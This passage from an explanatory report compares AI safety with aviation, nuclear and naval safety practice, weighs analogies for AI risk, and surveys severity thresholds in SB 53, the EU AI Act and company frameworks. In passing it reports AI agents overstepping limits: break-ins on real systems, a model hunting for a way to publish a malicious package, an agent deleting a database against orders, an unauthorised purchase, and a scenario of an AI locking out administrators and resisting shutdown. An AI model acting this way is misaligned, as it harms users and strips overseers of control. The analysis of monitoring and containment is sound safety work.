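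AI developers could collect three billion hours of operation much faster than an aircraft maker, since a million agents would need only 125 days. But those hours would count only if the conditions resembled later use, and a model that detects tests may behave differently in them. The developer will probably also replace the model within months and have to start counting again. Development assurance is also hard to apply to the model itself, because developers don't write its behaviour to requirements that a reviewer could check. It would work for the ordinary software around the model, including the sandbox, the permission checks and the off switch.

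### Safeguards that fail separately

Both industries assume that parts will fail. The FAA tells engineers to assume that any single part could fail during any flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic.

Nuclear engineers apply the idea through defence in depth. Ceramic pellets hold the fuel, metal tubes seal in the pellets, a steel vessel encloses the core, and in most designs a strong containment building surrounds the vessel. Engineers also try to prevent faults, correct them early, and cool the core in an emergency, and they plan for a meltdown and an evacuation in case all of that fails.

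Even an occasional shared cause can undo much of this protection. Suppose two backup generators each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. If one failure in 20 comes from a shared cause that disables both, they fail together about one time in 20,000. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment at once.

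Regulators do not always act on such lessons. An NRC task force studied the Fukushima accident, but the commission shelved its main recommendation, according to *Testing the NRC* (2019). The recommendation concerned how severe an accident plant owners had to plan for, and the commission kept the lower standard.

To account for shared causes, the FAA requires engineers to count several failures as one unless they can show that the failures are independent. Under that rule, an AI monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches would not count as a second safeguard unless engineers showed that the two fail independently.

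Hidden failures are also dangerous, because a broken backup may go unnoticed until someone needs it. The FAA introduced the rules in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) partly in response to accidents. They require manufacturers to limit the chance that a hidden failure and one other failure will together cause a catastrophe, and to specify the inspections needed to find hidden failures in time.

The Claude break-ins involved both a hidden failure, the open internet connection, and a model that would attack real systems. Regular inspections that tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment could have found the open connection. OpenAI's continual containment tests serve much the same purpose as aircraft inspections.

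Defence in depth transfers to AI better than numerical targets do because it doesn't require anyone to know how often a model misbehaves. A developer can assume that the model will try to escape and then check that an escape would need a separate failure elsewhere. But engineers usually calculate how well the layers would hold up against accidents such as flooding by a tsunami, whereas an AI system can search for a way in, as Mythos 5 did when it set out to publish its malicious package. Against a more capable system, developers would have to treat the layers as defences against an intelligent attacker, which is closer to computer security than to reactor safety.

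### Separating safety from the schedule

Robinson's call for slow planning has a precedent in the US Navy. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. The last of these was the nuclear submarine *Thresher*, which sank with 129 people aboard after a pipe joint failed. Within 54 days of the sinking, the Navy set up a system called SUBSAFE, which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described when it looked for lessons in other industries after the 2010 spill.

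Under SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, the US Navy divides decisions among three groups. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical group has approved, while a third group checks that everyone follows the rules. A manager who is running late therefore can't approve a riskier design to save time. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

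An AI company could separate these powers without a theory of how models fail. One group could set the conditions for a launch and another could check them, with neither responsible for the launch date. The Navy's slow pace would be much harder to copy. The Navy keeps a submarine for decades, so years of checking add only modestly to its cost. An AI company may replace a model before a review that long is finished, and it risks losing customers to a rival that skips the review. Robinson's proposal therefore requires either fewer new models or checks that carry over from one model to the next.

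### The industry that inspected itself

The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj thinks AI companies can take some of these steps without waiting for governments. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), he argues that if one of the largest firms behaves recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and that one serious accident could damage them all. He offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model, but still considers government regulation essential.

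In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Rees's history of American nuclear safety after the accident calls the companies *Hostages of Each Other*. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) notes that people in the industry like to say "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere".

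The National Commission describes how INPO worked in about 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent five or six weeks on an inspection, including two weeks at the plant. Some were permanent INPO staff and others were experts on loan from other power companies. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. It graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown.

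Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it immediately. The grades also affected insurance premiums, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

INPO gained this influence over time. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to CSIS, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. Its reputation owes much to the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors reported serious problems from 1984 onwards, including workers asleep on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several executives lost their jobs.

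The industry's record did improve. Emergency shutdowns became much less common, and the commission reports a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. It is harder to say how much INPO contributed, because the government changed its approach in the same period. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds evidence that plants became safer after politicians and regulators stopped favouring the industry. Both INPO and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

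Secrecy helped INPO to be frank with its members, but it also meant that the public could not read INPO's warnings. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC had not issued a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

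Two of the conditions that made INPO work are weak or missing in AI. The first is a shared financial interest in safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors have to contribute if one of them has a very costly accident. Devanney, a commentator who rates INPO well above the NRC, argues that this made them one another's insurers. Most power companies also had regional monopolies in the 1970s and 1980s, so they lost little business by helping a neighbour's plant. AI companies compete for the same customers and have no such shared liability. They do share a reputation, and CNAS (2025) warns that one large AI disaster could undermine public trust in AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power. But in Bhardwaj's own account, a reckless AI company can also lead the others to take more risks before any accident happens, a pressure that INPO's members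 hardly faced.

The second is a regulator with the power to act. INPO has no legal authority of its own, and it was the NRC that closed Peach Bottom. The commission concluded that self-policing can only supplement government oversight. Its example of self-policing without that oversight was a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

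The commission also listed obstacles to creating an equivalent of INPO for oil companies, and these obstacles apply at least as strongly to AI. Unlike nuclear plants, which stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, oil companies work in changing conditions. They also worry about revealing secrets to competitors and fear that cooperation could break competition law.

AI companies have nevertheless moved towards self-regulation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a joint body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the one that supervises American stockbrokers. On 29 September, after a meeting at the White House, the heads of leading AI companies committed to internal controls and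 outside analysts. President Trump opposes government regulation of AI. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight, and INPO's history supports this. A testing body could find lapses at an AI company comparable to operators sleeping on duty, but no American regulator can currently shut down a dangerous AI operation as the NRC can shut down a nuclear plant.

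### When safety rules cost lives

Critics of nuclear regulation draw a different lesson for AI policy. They argue that strict rules made reactors slow and expensive to build, so power companies burned coal instead, and the pollution killed far more people than reactor accidents have.

By one widely used estimate, based on European data, coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cause about 200 more deaths a year, or 8,000 over 40 years. A report by UN agencies predicted half as many eventual deaths, 4,000, among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million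 deaths by replacing fossil fuels.

Some rules may even have made plants less safe. Regulation (1987), a policy magazine, described welding codes that required workers to redo any weld with a tiny hole, although the repair could weaken the pipe. At Three Mile Island, security checks delayed experts who were needed inside.

It is much harder to show how many reactors the rules prevented. American power companies were cancelling orders before 1979, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and interest rates rose. Accidents also held the industry back. The commission blames the reaction to Three Mile Island, an accident that did little direct harm, for stopping the expansion of nuclear power in the United States for more than three decades. If so, better safety before 1979 might have led to more nuclear power and less coal. Some rules probably caused more deaths than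 they prevented, but this doesn't show that weaker regulation overall would have saved lives.

According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, US executive orders in 2025 reduced the NRC's independence and required shorter deadlines for licences. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that efforts to speed up nuclear projects, partly to supply AI data centres, could weaken long-established safety practices. Demand from AI is therefore adding to the pressure to relax the nuclear standards that Robinson is asking AI companies to copy.

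The critics' warning applies almost directly to AI that helps doctors or makes roads safer, because a slow approval process could cause more deaths than the system's errors would. The warning is less persuasive for systems that might escape human control. Analysts can compare coal with nuclear power because they have decades of data on pollution and have seen severe reactor accidents. Those accidents killed people and forced towns to evacuate, but the rest of the world could still count the deaths and change the rules.

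## How far comparisons with other technologies count as evidence

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation cite nuclear power. Robinson wants AI companies to copy its layers of safeguards, while critics of nuclear rules point to the deaths from coal plants that ran in place of reactors. Both comparisons are partly right, so it helps to have a way to judge how much evidence a comparison provides.

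In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold between different sets of things, even if the things themselves look nothing alike. In debates about AI, people use analogies to explain an idea, to suggest a safeguard or to support a prediction.

A comparison needs the least support when it is used only to explain a claim. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they can predict how a conflict with a superintelligence would end but not the steps leading there. Adler illustrates this with an ice cube in a cup of water, which will melt even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move. The comparison makes the claim easy to understand but gives no reason to believe it. People are confident that the ice will melt because they know some physics and have watched a lot of ice melt.

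A comparison doesn't need to be close to suggest a safeguard. OpenAI's researchers got the idea of letting raters stop a training run from Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the production line. A laboratory is not much like a car factory, but engineers can build the safeguard and test it where they want to use it.

Predictions are harder to support with comparisons. If someone argues that AI will probably do something because a similar technology did, the comparison has to be good evidence.

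### A test for predictions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting similarities is a poor test of an analogy's strength. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons, and concluded that they might well support life. He listed several similarities but had little idea which of them, if any, life depends on. A closer resemblance can even make a prediction worse. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which are more like the frozen Mars of today than the warmer Mars of the distant past, but ancient Mars was probably a better place for life.

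The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the entry, proposes two conditions. In the known case, the features that both cases share must be clearly connected to the feature being predicted. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it.

Bartha's example is from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so someone might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, we should look at why the result holds for rectangles. A rectangle's area is the product of two sides whose sum is fixed, and the product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers. If a box has sides a, b and c, its volume squared is the product of ab, bc and ca, and fixing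 the surface area fixes their sum. The reasoning for rectangles therefore also applies to boxes, and the guess is right.

Outside mathematics, a sound analogy usually shows only that a prediction is worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled electricity in the laboratory. He knew that metal points attracted electricity and suspected that they would attract lightning too, so he called for an experiment to find out.

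The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test for analogies can work. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, describes Norton's view that a particular fact about the cases justifies each analogy, rather than a general pattern of reasoning. Galileo could infer from spots of light in the Moon's dark part that it had mountains, because sunlight casts shadows there as it does on Earth. Both philosophers would want to know which fact links AI to the technology it is being compared with.

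### Space probes

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence with three difficult kinds of engineering. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) finds these comparisons informative but less conclusive than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

The comparison with space probes supports the claim that alignment methods have to work the first time it matters. Defects in a distant probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. Dangerous defects in a superintelligence might likewise appear only after it has done enormous damage.

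*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes how NASA lost contact with two spacecraft. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The designers had foreseen the need for repairs, but this error cut off the means of making them. Mars Observer went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

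In these cases, new conditions and limited means of repair do make failure more likely, but not certain. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, succeeded. Yudkowsky credits such successes to extreme caution and an excellent grasp of the physics, and he compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had recipes that worked but no real idea why. His pessimism therefore depends on the claim that developers understand their systems poorly, and the evidence for that claim has to come from AI research.

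The reasons repair would be impossible also differ. A probe is too far away to reach, however well it behaves. An AI system runs in buildings that people can enter, so it would be beyond their control only if it escaped or could stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to prove, among other things, that it could and would do so. The comparison shows how serious an escape could be, but not how likely one is.

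Yudkowsky makes a similar argument from the fall of France. The French expected a German army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which their main fortifications did not cover. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than the French could respond, and France had no second chance. But the Germans also had only one chance to surprise France that way, and their plan worked. Having only one try makes an error more serious, but it doesn't determine how likely the error is.

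### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can react, and its margin for error may be narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares use this comparison to argue that a relatively small change could let a superintelligence escape containment before anyone responded.

In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. If each generation of splits is 0.1% larger than the last, the power takes more than half a minute to double, because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65% in ordinary uranium fuel, emerge seconds late and slow the growth. If each generation grows by more than 0.65%, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power can double in a fraction of a second.

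The nearest equivalent in AI is a system that speeds up the research that produces its successors. This process would run away if each improvement made the next one arrive sooner, even as the remaining problems became harder. METR's estimate of the current speed-up inside Anthropic doesn't show whether this is happening, since a speed-up can level off. Researchers would need to measure how the speed-up changes as models improve. AI research also depends on chips, electricity and experiments, which people can withhold as long as they are in control.

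The reactor comparison is weak evidence that AI will run out of control, but it gives developers a good reason to install automatic shutdowns that don't wait for a person to act.

Nuclear history better supports a more modest prediction, that AI developers should expect surprises. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little. If experts with a detailed physical theory could miss something so important, AI developers, who have much less theory, could too. But a surprise can also be a weaker result than expected, as when another bomb in the same series produced only about a tenth of its predicted yield.

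### Computer security

Computer security is the strongest of the three comparisons. An ordinary user encounters a rare flaw only by chance, but an attacker searches for it. Suppose a filter fails on one message in a million. Someone who sends a hundred ordinary messages has about a one-in-10,000 chance of getting past it. An attacker who tries a million random messages has a 63% chance, and one who learns from near misses will do better. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that safeguards must hold in unusual cases as well as typical ones, because the attacker may be the AI itself.

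This connection has already appeared in AI systems. Mythos 5, for example, kept looking for a way to publish its malicious package until it found one. This supports the prediction that a capable system trying to get past a barrier will find flaws that ordinary use would not reveal.

It doesn't show that future systems will usually try. Developers can also copy the system, reset it, retrain it and test the same defence on it thousands of times, which a bank can't do with a burglar. Most organisations that are hacked repair the flaw and carry on, so this comparison gives little support to the claim that a single failure would be final. For that claim, the book relies on the space probes, where failure is final for a quite different reason.

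### Choosing a chimpanzee or a golden retriever

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, objected that people often choose analogies about AI risk for the image they create. One compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asked why the analogy didn't use a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee example shows that good treatment doesn't guarantee a safe adult, but it provides no evidence that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

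Barnett's larger complaint is that listeners mistake such analogies for models of how AI works. He accepts analogies as explanations, but he thinks anyone who uses them as evidence should look for all the relevant cases, including the reassuring ones, and work out how often each outcome occurs.

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution has a similar weakness. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people ended up craving ice cream and crisps. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise leave it with goals its developers never intended. Evolution shows that such a mismatch is possible, but a single case is weak evidence of how often to expect one. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers to pause it, run tests and make changes. Barnett thinks it is at least as reasonable to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime.

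Readers replied that sceptics use analogies too. Some optimists argue that aligning an AI is like teaching a person good behaviour, except that developers can also read and edit every number in its network. One reader thought Barnett made future AI systems sound like children by describing them as "born directly into our society" and shaped by people. Barnett answered that he had labelled this description a picture rather than an argument.

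Another reader defended analogies by citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that nobody can think without them. That may be true, but it doesn't make any particular analogy good evidence, and Barnett was asking for more care with analogies, not a ban. A more practical defence is that readers can easily challenge an explicit comparison, whereas a phrase such as "straightforward extrapolation" can hide the same kind of assumption.

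### Viruses and seven other comparisons

Carlsmith has compared dangerous AI with an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain once it is out. The comparison partly holds, because software can also copy itself and spread from machine to machine.

However, biology can be an unhelpful general guide to AI risk. A human virus has to attack the body, which changes slowly and has been studied by doctors for centuries. An AI system could cause harm through computers, markets, weapons or persuasion, so there is no single target to defend. A virus also mutates without a plan, whereas an AI system may work out why a defence stopped it and try something else. Laboratories can usually choose precautions for a known organism before handling it, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. AI companies also try to put their systems into as many homes and offices as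 possible, while almost everyone wants to keep dangerous viruses out.

Seven other comparisons are common in discussions of how to govern AI. Each captures something useful but leaves out something policymakers would need to know.

| Comparison | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | Their reasoning may be unlike a person's | People build AI, train it on human writing and can inspect and edit its parameters |
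| The brain | Networks of simple units become more capable as they grow | AI learns by a different method, and companies can own and copy it |
| The neocortex, the brain's outer layer | A newer, more capable part can serve older goals | The neocortex cannot survive without the body, but AI may come to run with little human help |
| Climate change | Each country benefits from the others' restraint and is tempted to avoid its own | Climate change takes decades, AI can change within a few years, and scientists agree less about its risks |
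| Electricity | Almost every industry can use it, and most buy it from large suppliers | Electricity has no goals and cannot plan |
| The Industrial Revolution | Machines replace human effort, and their owners may benefit long before workers do | AI may change work faster and affect offices and services more |
| Nuclear fission | A few suppliers control an essential input, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips | Governments first developed fission for war, while companies lead in AI, which spreads more easily |

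Different comparisons lead people to propose different institutions. Those who compare AI to climate change tend to want a scientific panel like the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, while those who compare it to nuclear fission tend to want inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both could exist, but a panel that only summarises research could not stop a dangerous project.

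Sometimes the history behind a comparison is wrong. Supporters of secrecy in AI research often cite Leo Szilard, a physicist who persuaded colleagues not to publish some of their work on fission. In the popular version, this kept Germany from learning that pure graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor, so its scientists chose heavy water, which was scarce. The historian Mark Walker found in German records that one scientist had identified the problem with impure graphite and told the army how to fix it. The army chose heavy water mainly because of cost. The story is therefore poor evidence for secrecy in AI research, though secrecy may still be wise for some of that research.

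### When no precedent is allowed to count

People can be too sceptical of comparisons with other technologies. When someone forecasts an AI disaster, a critic may reply that people wrongly predicted disaster from many earlier technologies. The forecaster can answer that AI is different because it might be smarter than people, copy itself and improve itself. Those differences could be important. But if the forecaster uses them to dismiss every unwelcome precedent, and assumes that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle a critic mentions, no evidence can count against the forecast.

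In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) charge that accounts of AI catastrophe cannot be falsified. They also complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. Their company has an interest in the outcome because, as they acknowledge, critics say its work will destroy the world. The charge of unfalsifiability still needs an answer.

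It is better to start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases, and then judge how far AI's special features should change it. Suppose that 50 earlier warnings of global catastrophe from a new technology all proved wrong. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary correct warning and one imaginary wrong one to the record, which gives the next warning a 1 in 52 chance of being right, or about 2%. If the specific evidence about AI is five times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it isn't, the chance rises to about 9%.

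Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%, according to Kraus. Raising an estimate from 2% to 99.5% requires evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Anyone who believes the higher figure should be able to say which evidence is that strong.

The base rate of extinction warnings coming true is zero partly because nobody would be alive to record one that did. Other precedents, such as how long industries take to adopt new machines or how often new engineering projects fail at first, don't have this selection bias.

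Forecasters can also justify setting a precedent aside by naming a specific difference that makes it a poor guide to AI. Electricity never replaced most office workers, but this is weak evidence about whether AI will, because AI can write reports and electricity by itself cannot. Forecasters also have to be consistent. If AI is too unusual for the record of past false alarms to count, it may also be too unusual for space probes to count. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI's unusual features mostly make the task harder. Nuclear weapons, they note, can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons developed from deadly explosives, whereas AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

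### Electricity or fission?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to limit who can buy very large numbers of advanced AI chips. The history of electricity suggests that it shouldn't, because much of the benefit came as thousands of businesses found their own uses for electric power, and AI is also useful in almost every industry. The history of fission suggests the opposite. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, so controls on these materials have slowed the spread of weapons. Similarly, only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Both comparisons rest on a real connection that could also hold for AI, so the government needs facts about AI to choose between them.

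Whether electricity or nuclear fission is the better comparison for AI chips depends on how much harm one buyer could do. Someone who misuses electricity might burn down a factory, but someone with a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. Electricity is the better guide if the worst result of misusing a large group of chips is a wave of fraud that banks and police can deal with, and fission is the better guide if the worst result is an AI system that nobody can shut down. The break-ins of 2026 show that developers can lose track of what their systems are doing, but they don't show that people would be unable to regain control.

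The government would also need to know how long chips will remain a bottleneck. Better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, much faster than they reduce the uranium needed for a bomb. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves each year. A ban on groups of more than 10,000 chips would then prevent that system for a little over three years. If the number fell by two-thirds each year, the ban would work for about two years. If it stayed the same, the ban could work for as long as governments enforced it.

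How disruptive a limit on the largest groups of chips would be depends on who else needs that many. If hospitals and small firms can rent a few chips at a time to run existing models, the limit would hardly affect them, just as controls on uranium don't stop people from using electric lights. But if ordinary uses come to need equally large groups, the limit could hold back much of the economy. Researchers could probably settle this within months using cloud companies' records. The decision should depend most on how much harm one buyer could do, which is much harder to find out.

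## How laws and company rules set severity thresholds

Legislators and AI developers have to specify which harms a company must report, prepare for or refuse to risk, even though nobody has worked out how much harm one AI system could do. Most define these harms by a death toll, a sum of money or the phrase "loss of control". The sums differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the phrase has at least two meanings.

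### Two meanings of "loss of control"

The EU's Code of Practice shows developers of general-purpose AI models how to comply with the EU AI Act. It lists loss of control among the risks they must assess and applies the term when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses the term more narrowly, for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

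As Stix and colleagues point out, the Replit deletion fits the Code's wording but not the report's. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing and it deleted the database anyway, so he could not reliably direct it. But he could stop using the product at any time, which is a clear path to regaining control. The same is true of a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without permission after a user told it only to find the cheapest option.

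Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include cases as small as one deleted database. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market. This reading is sensible, but a developer has to infer it from the surrounding text.

The report's wording also has a timing problem. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. In the middle of the crisis, nobody has a clear path to regaining control. People eventually find one and take the systems offline, although the AI resists and recovery takes a long time. An official who had to decide on the second day whether people had lost control would not know whether they would later regain it.

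A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control to include any system that breaks its operators' rules or works beyond its intended scope, which would cover many ordinary software problems. Older industries offer little guidance. In aviation the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended path, and in nuclear regulation that someone has misplaced a radioactive source.

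A broad definition of loss of control suits a reporting rule, because small failures can reveal a flaw before it does serious damage, while a narrow one suits a forecast of catastrophe. Switching between the two causes confusion. If one person says that loss of control happens every week and another gives it a 5% chance this century, they may only be using different definitions.

### Apollo's scale

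In a November 2025 study for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to see what researchers describe when they write about losing control of AI. They kept the 40 scenarios that explained how the harm would come about and fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate what the outcome would cost. For six of those, they found an existing estimate of a similar disaster, and for the rest they made their own rough calculations.

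They then proposed three categories. A *deviation* does limited harm and is easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation.

Stix and colleagues set the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage. This is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security decided which events were serious enough to count as national ones. The original threshold was $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, but only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to power stations would therefore count as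 a national event for Homeland Security but as a deviation for Stix and colleagues.

To place scenarios on a chart, the team converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100. Their formula is

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1.4 billion scores about 62, because its base-10 logarithm (about 9.15) is about 62% of the logarithm of $550 trillion (about 14.74), the cost the team assigned to extinction. Extinction scores 100, and the least expensive of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

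A logarithmic scale is reasonable because the scenarios differ in cost by a factor of more than 10,000, but it makes the scores easy to misread. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds just under seven points, so a loss of $23 million scores 50 even though it is a tiny fraction of the loss at the top of the scale. The dollar value assigned to extinction is also low, at about $69,000 for each of 8 billion people, whereas US policymakers value a single life at roughly $10 million.

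A more serious weakness, which the team acknowledges, is that one dollar figure is used for both severity and persistence, because few scenarios include details on how hard the harm would be to stop. The researchers argue that longer disasters usually cost more, as with blackouts, heatwaves and recessions, which is true on average but not in every case.

A trading system that lost $30 billion in a minute and then stopped by itself would score 71 for persistence, even though there was nothing left to interrupt. A program that copied itself from server to server for ten years, and that nobody could get rid of, would score 47 if it did only $10 million of damage. Anyone choosing where to put emergency engineers would want those scores reversed. Stix and colleagues call the chart experimental and invite others to find better measures, such as rating how badly each person's health suffers.

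The study also concludes from the lack of small scenarios that researchers don't use "loss of control" for small events. But scenario writers choose disasters because disasters worry them, and the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate. The study's chart also leaves out gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because its outcome is too uncertain to price.

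### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California was the first American state to put a severity threshold for frontier models into law. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

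The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

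New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definitions as California's law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the act, uses California's figures but gives developers 72 hours to report. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

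The number 50 seems to have come more from negotiation than from calculation. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the figure at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York also started from 100 deaths. Aviation regulators, by contrast, based their numbers on an accident record.

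The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Its "serious incidents" include a single death; serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no monetary threshold.

Companies have set much higher thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm" but doesn't attach a death toll to its capability levels. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each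 version.

| Rule | People | Money | Reversibility | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion of property | Not considered | The model contributes materially |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, no figure | Only for critical infrastructure | The system leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |
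| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | The harm is immediate or nobody could remedy it | The harm was not feasible with earlier tools |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions, as an example | Not considered | The model causes it directly, and it would not have happened otherwise |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Not considered separately | The model adds to the expected harm |

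The thresholds differ partly because the rules have different purposes. The European definition determines what a company must report after an incident, while the companies' definitions determine which dangers require special safeguards before release. A low threshold is less burdensome when it triggers a report than when it triggers a safeguard. California's SB 53 uses a single definition of catastrophe for both purposes. Under that law, a model that could help someone kill 500 people poses a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI has to plan for it even though it falls below the company's 2025 definition of severe harm.

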